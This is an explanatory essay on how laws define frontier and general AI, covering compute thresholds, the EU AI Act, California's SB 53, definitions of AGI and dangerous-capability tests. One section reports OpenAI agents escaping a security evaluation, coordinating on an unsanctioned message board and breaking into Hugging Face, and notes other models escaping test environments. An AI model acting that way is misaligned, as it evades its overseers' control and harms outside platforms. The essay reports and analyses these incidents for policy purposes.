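# Regulating advanced AI before agreeing what counts as frontier or general

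## What does a law on advanced AI have to define?

A law on advanced artificial intelligence has to define which models or companies it covers, and in late 2026 people in the United States still disagreed about how to do that. A federal bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted, and that leaked in October, set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computation used to train a model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued again on 30 November that smaller developers would bear the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could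 Raise Costs*, 2026). The argument for such a low threshold is that training methods keep improving, so a developer may soon be able to build a model with worrying abilities using far less computation than the leaders use today.

### Trigger, duty and enforcer

Any regulatory law has a scope trigger, a duty and a body that enforces the duty. The scope trigger is the fact that brings a person, a model or an act under the law, and the duty is what the covered party must then do. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, July 2026) describes a bill with all three. Its trigger is a training cost of $100 million or more, and its duty is to have a kill switch. The Department of Homeland Security would enforce the duty and could order a company to throttle a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

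California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is milder. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the California Department of Technology's published definitions. All developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified one, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the most demanding duties, according to the National Law Review. The state's Attorney General enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

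People who dislike the same bill may dislike different parts of it. Sacks objected to the threshold for coverage in Anthropic's draft, but allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the enforcement. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted the government to be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would not address Mowshowitz's objection, and a faster shutdown power would presumably make Sacks more worried about the threshold.

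In general, the heavier the duty, the more a disputed trigger matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up has trained a model and can't tell whether the law covers it. If the only duty is to publish a report that costs $50,000 to write, the company will probably write it. If the same trigger instead requires a licence that takes six months and costs $20 million in lost sales, it becomes worth spending a million dollars on lawyers to argue that the model falls outside the definition, or redesigning the next training run to stop just short of it. The public also has more at stake when the duty is heavier. If a model escapes a reporting duty, the public loses one document, but if it escapes a duty to have a shutdown mechanism, it keeps running and no official has the power to stop it.

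The duties proposed for AI companies were quickly getting heavier at the end of 2026. On 18 November the Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), put forward recommendations for mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The baseline standards would bind all AI companies, but the announcement describes independent oversight as being for "powerful" models, so someone will have to define "powerful". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, and another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators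 inside the companies. Within a year or two, a definition that now determines which companies must publish a report could determine which may release a product. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Catching too much and catching too little

A trigger is over-inclusive when it covers models or firms that the law has no good reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses ones that the drafters were worried about. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) treats over-inclusion as a compliance tax, because developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk still pay for audits, risk frameworks and reports. Under-inclusion exempts risky systems from the only rules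 that legislators wrote for them. The California Legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models its definition might miss, from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

Legislators can rarely measure the risk they are worried about. The Institute for Law & AI observes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) that training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk it poses. A single compute threshold can therefore be wrong in both directions at once. It can catch a very large model that is harmless and miss a small but risky one that a developer made by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up much of the same behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Raising the threshold excludes more harmless models but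 misses more risky ones, and lowering it does the reverse, so only a better proxy can reduce both errors together.

California's legislators tried both kinds of repair in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance test was meant to catch efficient newcomers. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost, so that inexpensive models would fall outside the bill as computing got cheaper.

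The May version also mixed two kinds of legal test. A bright-line rule settles in advance what the law covers, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour or a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A flexible standard names a quality, such as "a safe speed" or SB 1047's "could reasonably be expected", and leaves someone to apply it to the facts, usually later. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had one of each. Its broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered models that were very good at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts acquire chemical or biological weapons. Its placeholder definition set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

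A company could check itself against the computation threshold before it started training. It couldn't do the same with the broad definition, since evaluators generally can't measure what a model can do until it exists, and even then it is hard to measure well. But a model that could help with a weapon and had used half the stated computation would meet the broad definition and fall below the threshold. Rules like the threshold are easy to apply and predict, which also makes them easy to stay just below. Standards like the broad definition are harder to evade and age better, but a firm may learn only from a regulator or a court whether the law covered it. In the meantime, cautious firms do more than they need to and careless ones do less.

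Legislators can combine a compute threshold with a test of capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer may rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### "Frontier" and "general"

The usual terms for advanced AI make laws harder to draft. "Frontier", for example, covers different models at different times. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time, and in May 2026 he listed seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models had overtaken them by the end of the year. Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. When the Institute for Law & AI was writing in 2024, the most capable models had used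 at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of a 10^26 threshold. Leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, ten times that threshold.

Whether the line should move depends on why people care about the frontier. One reason is that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do. US chemicals law applies the same idea when it treats any substance missing from a federal list as new and subjects it to extra control. By that reasoning, a model should leave the frontier category once regulators understand it, and the line should rise with the state of the art. The other reason is that a model may be dangerous. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out, so a rising line would release it from the law while it was as dangerous as before. The word "frontier" covers both concerns, and a drafter who doesn't choose between them will write a definition that serves one of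 them badly.

"General" is hard to define because generality is a matter of degree. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and explains tax law clearly qualifies, and a chess program clearly doesn't. A model sold only for programming is harder to classify, because it also reads instructions in English, plans projects, searches documentation and writes manuals. Whether it qualifies depends on how finely tasks are divided, how well the model must perform them, and how broad a range counts as wide. A law can still set a threshold, as legislatures did when they chose 18 as the start of adulthood, but people with something at stake will keep contesting where it is set.

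The breadth of a model's abilities also does not track its danger very closely. The Biden order set a training-compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the one for general models, evidently because a narrow model can be dangerous too.

### Four strategies and six tests

Legislators have four main ways to set a law's scope. They can go by the compute used to train a model. They can cover models that can do certain dangerous things or have caused certain kinds of damage. They can select companies by size or spending, regardless of which models those companies build. Or they can regulate activities, such as training, releasing or operating a system, regardless of who does them or what the system is called.

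Actual laws combine several criteria. SB 53 uses compute to define a frontier developer and revenue to identify the large ones, and deploying a new or modified model triggers the duty to publish. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would include a revenue threshold in the definition of "frontier developer" itself, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

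Regulating an activity, such as releasing untested systems, appeals to people tired of arguing about definitions because it doesn't seem to require defining "frontier". People often confuse whether a law can do without a disputed definition with whether it can make less depend on one. Even if every workable law needs a disputed definition somewhere, a legislature might still be able to make less depend on it, for example by putting a light duty on everyone and a heavy one on only a few.

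The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* is a useful starting point for comparing the strategies' triggers. Officials who review SB 53's definitions must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it (ideally before training begins), how simple the question is to settle, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The present definition does fairly well on timing because it counts computing power that a developer "intends to use" as well as what it has already used.

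These are good tests, but they all favour rules over standards, and a silly rule could pass them. A law covering every company whose name begins with A would be knowable in advance, simple and verifiable, but a company could escape it by changing its name. A trigger should therefore also be hard to avoid. SB 53 makes it less useful to split up the training or the company, because it adds the computation for later fine-tuning to that of the original run and affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A trigger should also be lasting, so that it still covers the right things as methods and prices change. And it should be proportionate, with burdens that match the danger and don't fall hardest on the firms least able to bear them, which is Sacks's complaint about 10^25.

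The six tests conflict with each other. The more closely a trigger tracks real danger, the harder it usually is for a developer to tell before training whether the law will apply.

### Why look at finance

US financial law has had this kind of problem for much longer. A security is, roughly, a stake or claim that people buy as an investment, such as a share or a bond. A commodity is ordinarily an interchangeable good such as wheat, oil or gold, though the legal term is much broader. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a price, a rate or an event. The main kinds are futures (agreements to buy or sell later at a price fixed now), options (the right to do so, without the obligation) and swaps (exchanges of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a floating one). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities, and the Commodity Futures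 Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most swaps. A product's legal category therefore determines which agency regulates it and under what rules, and at times has determined whether any agency does. Congress passed the basic securities statutes in 1933 and 1934 and the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936, when most futures trading was in farm goods. When the swaps market grew up in the 1980s, and again after bitcoin appeared in 2009, firms, regulators and courts had to fight over which existing category covered the new product. Those disputes have gone on long enough to produce results, whereas SB 53 became law only in September 2025.

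## How well have compute thresholds worked?

Events in 2026 have already exposed weaknesses in the compute threshold that California's SB 53 uses as its main trigger. The EU and New York also use compute thresholds, so these weaknesses matter outside California.

### Counting the operations

Analysts usually estimate training compute from two numbers: how many parameters a model has, and how many tokens it reads in training. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes two operations plus four, so

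training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the standard estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. It is below the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53, which therefore doesn't treat it as a frontier model.

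Hardware records allow a second estimate of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that an NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the Meta model would need about 200,000 chip-weeks. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so anyone making the estimate has to know or guess by how much.

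Both methods suit pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training is harder to count. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever worked. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to leave both kinds of training out of the count. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring it. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and SB 53 counts it. The EU AI Act counts all work that improves a model before release, including generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

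A regulator who counts all these operations correctly can still badly underestimate a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a technique adds 1% to the total compute but makes the model perform like one trained with five times as much, the count will barely reflect the improvement.

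Distillation makes the choice of counting rule matter even more. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 15 trillion tokens, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. But generating the tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the EU's count includes all the compute used to generate the tokens, the small model exceeds the EU's threshold.

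No law counts the compute that a model uses once it is running. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a single request takes very little compute, but that answering users can eventually take several orders of magnitude more than training did if a model is widely used. A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which often improves the answer but doesn't add to the compute that the law counts. The article also found no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

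### The lines in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold. Developers planning a training run above it had to notify the government, explain how they were protecting the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

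The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is still law. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added two more figures, as indicators rather than fixed rules. The first is 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as general-purpose unless its abilities are narrow. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, so the category includes some models that run on a laptop. The second figure applies to companies that modify somebody else's model, which take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Meta model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

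SB 53 has a single compute threshold and, unlike the EU's act, gives officials no way to designate a model that falls below it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by, among other changes, excluding foundation models below the threshold and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

New York's legislators tried to address distillation in the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from those at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has since enacted its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American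 Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in all three states as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that modest bills that followed existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

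### The argument for a compute line

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mostly on grounds of timing. A regulator who wants to watch a dangerous model being trained has to know which training runs to watch before anyone can test the result. Developers already know roughly how much compute they will use at that stage because they must budget for it. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works.

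The threshold should also be hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. A developer who cuts a training run short to escape the law gives up some of the capability that legislators were worried about. And because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives another reason to watch the largest models in particular, since abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing scoring often measures what matters, since people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes.

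None of these authors wanted compute to decide very much. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the tests should then determine which precautions the developer must take. They would accept some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Some of the bills now in Congress might go much further and use the same threshold to decide whose products a government may block.

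### The argument against

A first filter can be over-inclusive, because testing will clear the harmless models. But if it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to test that model. So the strongest evidence against compute thresholds comes from models that are more capable than their compute would suggest.

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, collected examples in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed number to be much use. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Their reply is a fair answer to the complaint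 that compute is a crude measure of risk, since a filter can be crude, but it doesn't address the models that the filter misses.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan took the argument further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that the size of the main training run was becoming a worse guide to the finished model because developers were getting more of their improvements from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They preferred to regulate the largest developers as companies.

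California's own expert advisers also criticized fixed thresholds in a 2025 report, finding them both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The legislature enacted a fixed threshold anyway, presumably because it is much easier to apply.

Heim and Koessler accepted that more efficient training methods would make compute thresholds less useful by weakening the link between compute and risk. They thought this might happen gradually, which was a reasonable view when they were writing.

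### Evidence from 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, the figure includes post-training, so it is broadly comparable with California's count.

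This is a problem for SB 53's threshold. A company that has trained one model above the line remains a frontier developer, but it only has to publish transparency reports for models that are themselves above the line. So Anthropic could have released several of the year's most capable models without having to publish a report on any of them under the law, though it publishes long safety reports voluntarily. "Most" does leave room for exceptions, and in the same thread Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

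Nesov's comments also show how much a well-informed outsider's estimate of compute can change. He had previously guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters (those used for any given token) and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, for a total of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he changed his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which moved his estimate from well above California's threshold to below it. Heim and Koessler are right that a chip supplier could verify the total, but somebody would have to require it, because developers generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

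A fixed threshold goes out of date at a partly predictable rate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every 30 months. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would need only about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026, half the EU's threshold.

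Progress in 2026 may have been faster than that. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

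More compute alone would struggle to produce such a speed-up, because under the usual scaling laws each further fall in loss of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. Tenobrus, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. The record is limited as evidence because it covers one company's models on one company's code, and loss figures alone cannot separate better methods from bigger training runs. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, they also leave out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. The loss curve may therefore understate how much more developers now get from a given amount of compute.

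McCandlish proposes lowering the compute threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, not just the size of a single training run.

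David Sacks considers the same threshold about 100 times too low to mark the frontier, according to EconoTimes. His figure for the frontier, 10^27 FLOP, is plausible for the largest models. The largest 2024 models used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and two years of the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported would bring that to 8 × 10^26. But if McCandlish is also right, frontier models now differ in compute by a factor of ten or more. A threshold of 10^27 would miss most of the year's Claude models.

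Sacks has a stronger argument about which other companies a lower threshold would cover. At its rated speed, an A100 needs about 9 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that is $13 million, or perhaps $30 million at realistic speeds. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will keep falling as chips improve. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers, as McCandlish described it, would address much of this objection, but lawmakers would then also have to define "large". Without such a limit, keeping up with efficient models means lowering the threshold repeatedly, and each reduction will cover more companies whose models are far from the frontier.

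### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People who asked for laws on frontier AI had this sort of event in mind, but California's law, SB 53, did not apply. By late August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

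There are two possible explanations for why the law didn't cover the incident, and they call for different changes to the law. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, saying that relying on 10^26 operations alone had left the incident outside the law, according to IT之家. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Reporting threshold" could refer to the amount of compute, but it could equally refer to the kind of incident that a developer has to report.

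SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a frontier model's parameters or because the developer lost control of the model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

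Nobody has reported that the break-in killed or injured anyone, or did damage on anything like that scale. The remaining possibility is deception. One could argue that agents using a secret message board were evading OpenAI's controls, and that a hacking test is not designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued the opposite, or that the episode didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. So even if the agents ran on a model far above 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI might well have had no obligation to the state.

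If the model was below the threshold, nothing it did could count as an incident, because every category of incident requires a frontier model. McCandlish may be right that it was below, but he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he was not speaking from direct knowledge of OpenAI's model. Whether or not he is right, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably not have guaranteed a report unless the legislature had also widened the definition of an incident.

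Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. The final version of SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold and added a minimum training cost, so it would have done no better if the compute threshold was the problem. But it defined incidents more broadly, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener's complaint therefore makes most sense if SB 53's narrower definition excluded the break-in.

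*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's November report, recommends changes to both parts of the law. According to the Governor's release, the recommendations followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Expanded incident reporting would address the definition, and baseline standards for all AI companies would reduce how much depends on the compute threshold.

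If SB 53 had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is unclear how much the state would have learned from the notice. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report an incident without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

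## Can a law define AI by what it can do or the harm it could cause?

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, a legislature could instead define the models it regulates by their abilities. The EU's AI Act does this, with one capability definition for general-purpose models and another for the most powerful of them.

### The EU's definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, and it exempts models still in research or prototyping. It gives no way to count tasks, so the Commission used compute instead. The working paper for its guidelines proposed about 10^22 FLOP as a proxy for generality, and the final version raised the figure to 10^23, according to *EU Commission* (2025),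 a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. A text model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Officials would have presumed it general under the first figure but not under the second, with no change to the model or the Act.

The duties on systemic risk depend on "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, benchmarks and other technical tools can establish that a model has these capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

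When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces from Annex XIII of the Act. Three describe what went into the model: its parameters, its data and its training compute. Another covers the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. Only one is mainly about ability, and it covers benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The last two measure popularity, and the Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could presumably designate a very popular model whose abilities were some way behind the best.

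Measuring models against the current leaders keeps the definition up to date without an amendment. But a developer who starts training in January for release in September can't know what its competitors will have released by then, so it can't be sure whether the law will cover its model. Read literally, the definition also covers very few models. Suppose the three best models score 90, 86 and 80 on a combined test. Only the first matches the most advanced, so the law wouldn't cover the second, even if it would have led the field three months earlier.

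Someone therefore has to choose a reference model. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, shows how this might work. A tester runs the model on a set of existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal components analysis, a statistical technique, then finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Earlier research found that three such combinations explained 97% of the variation. If the model's weighted score reaches that of the reference model, it counts as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as its example, but leaves the actual choice to the enforcement authority and recommends updating the whole procedure every six months.

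With a published reference model, a developer could at least check where its own model stands. But "most advanced" would then mean "as good as the model officials last picked", and the choice between GPT-4o and a 2026 model would decide whether the law covered dozens of companies or a handful. The score also measures general ability, which is only loosely related to danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves note that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing what a model can do in biology.

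### Attempts to define AGI

An absolute definition would stay the same when a competitor released something better. Several groups have tried to write one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with about the breadth of human ability. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply that, someone would have to decide whether "most" refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and whether the humans are average workers or the best ones. Whether a system qualifies could also change with the economy, since a task loses much of its market value once a machine can do it cheaply.

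In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale that rates systems separately on breadth and performance. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. The higher levels are set at the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and finally outperforming everyone. The researchers classed the ChatGPT of the time as emerging AGI. The percentiles are much more precise than the charter, but they depend on a list of tasks, and the researchers left building a full benchmark to later work.

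Dan Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to a usable measurement in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide these abilities into ten areas worth 10% each, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which alone limits a system's total to 90%.

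These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a system does most office work better than experienced staff but forgets each job as soon as it has finished. It might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, it would fail Hendrycks's test, and its DeepMind level would depend on which tasks the assessor included. A legislature could pick one definition and accept the odd results, but AGI would still be a strange choice of safety threshold, because a system could fall well short of all these definitions and still help someone make a pathogen.

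### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Large sums of money once depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the agreement covered only "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was more precise, but a very profitable product with unremarkable capabilities could have passed it.

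In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified that AGI had been reached, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI and would run through 2032. The contract also used a numerical measure, setting compute thresholds for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI.

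The revenue share was 20%, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On a hypothetical $40 billion of annual revenue, that would be $8 billion. OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so the panel could have expected the companies to argue hard over the wording.

The companies changed the terms again before there was any verdict on whether AGI had been reached. In February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. In April Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

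Two companies with strong reasons to get the definition right tried a concept, a profit figure and a panel before settling on a date and a cap. They may have had other motives, because the same deal let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Still, the end of 2030 is much easier to agree on than the arrival of AGI. A legislature can't copy them so easily, because it wants the heavier duties to apply when AI becomes dangerous, and nobody knows when that will happen.

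### Testing for dangerous abilities

Lawmakers can use capability as a trigger without defining AGI. They could name the abilities that worry them, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided, and cover any model that has one. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, develop and regularly update such a definition. It objects to compute thresholds mainly because two models with identical abilities can face different rules. It also cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, although no model on the market had done so when President Biden's order introduced that threshold.

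Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, would give the federal government, working with CAISI, the power to designate models, so that developers face one current standard rather than several state ones. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 on less than 10^26 FLOP strengthen the case for both proposals. A working capability test would have covered them if they were dangerous, however little compute they used. It would also have exempted a huge model with mediocre capabilities.

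A test that works is hard to find. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, thought it premature to write mandatory assessments into law because experts had not agreed on which ones to run. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Models had become much better in between, but experts apparently still had not agreed on how to test them for the worst risks.

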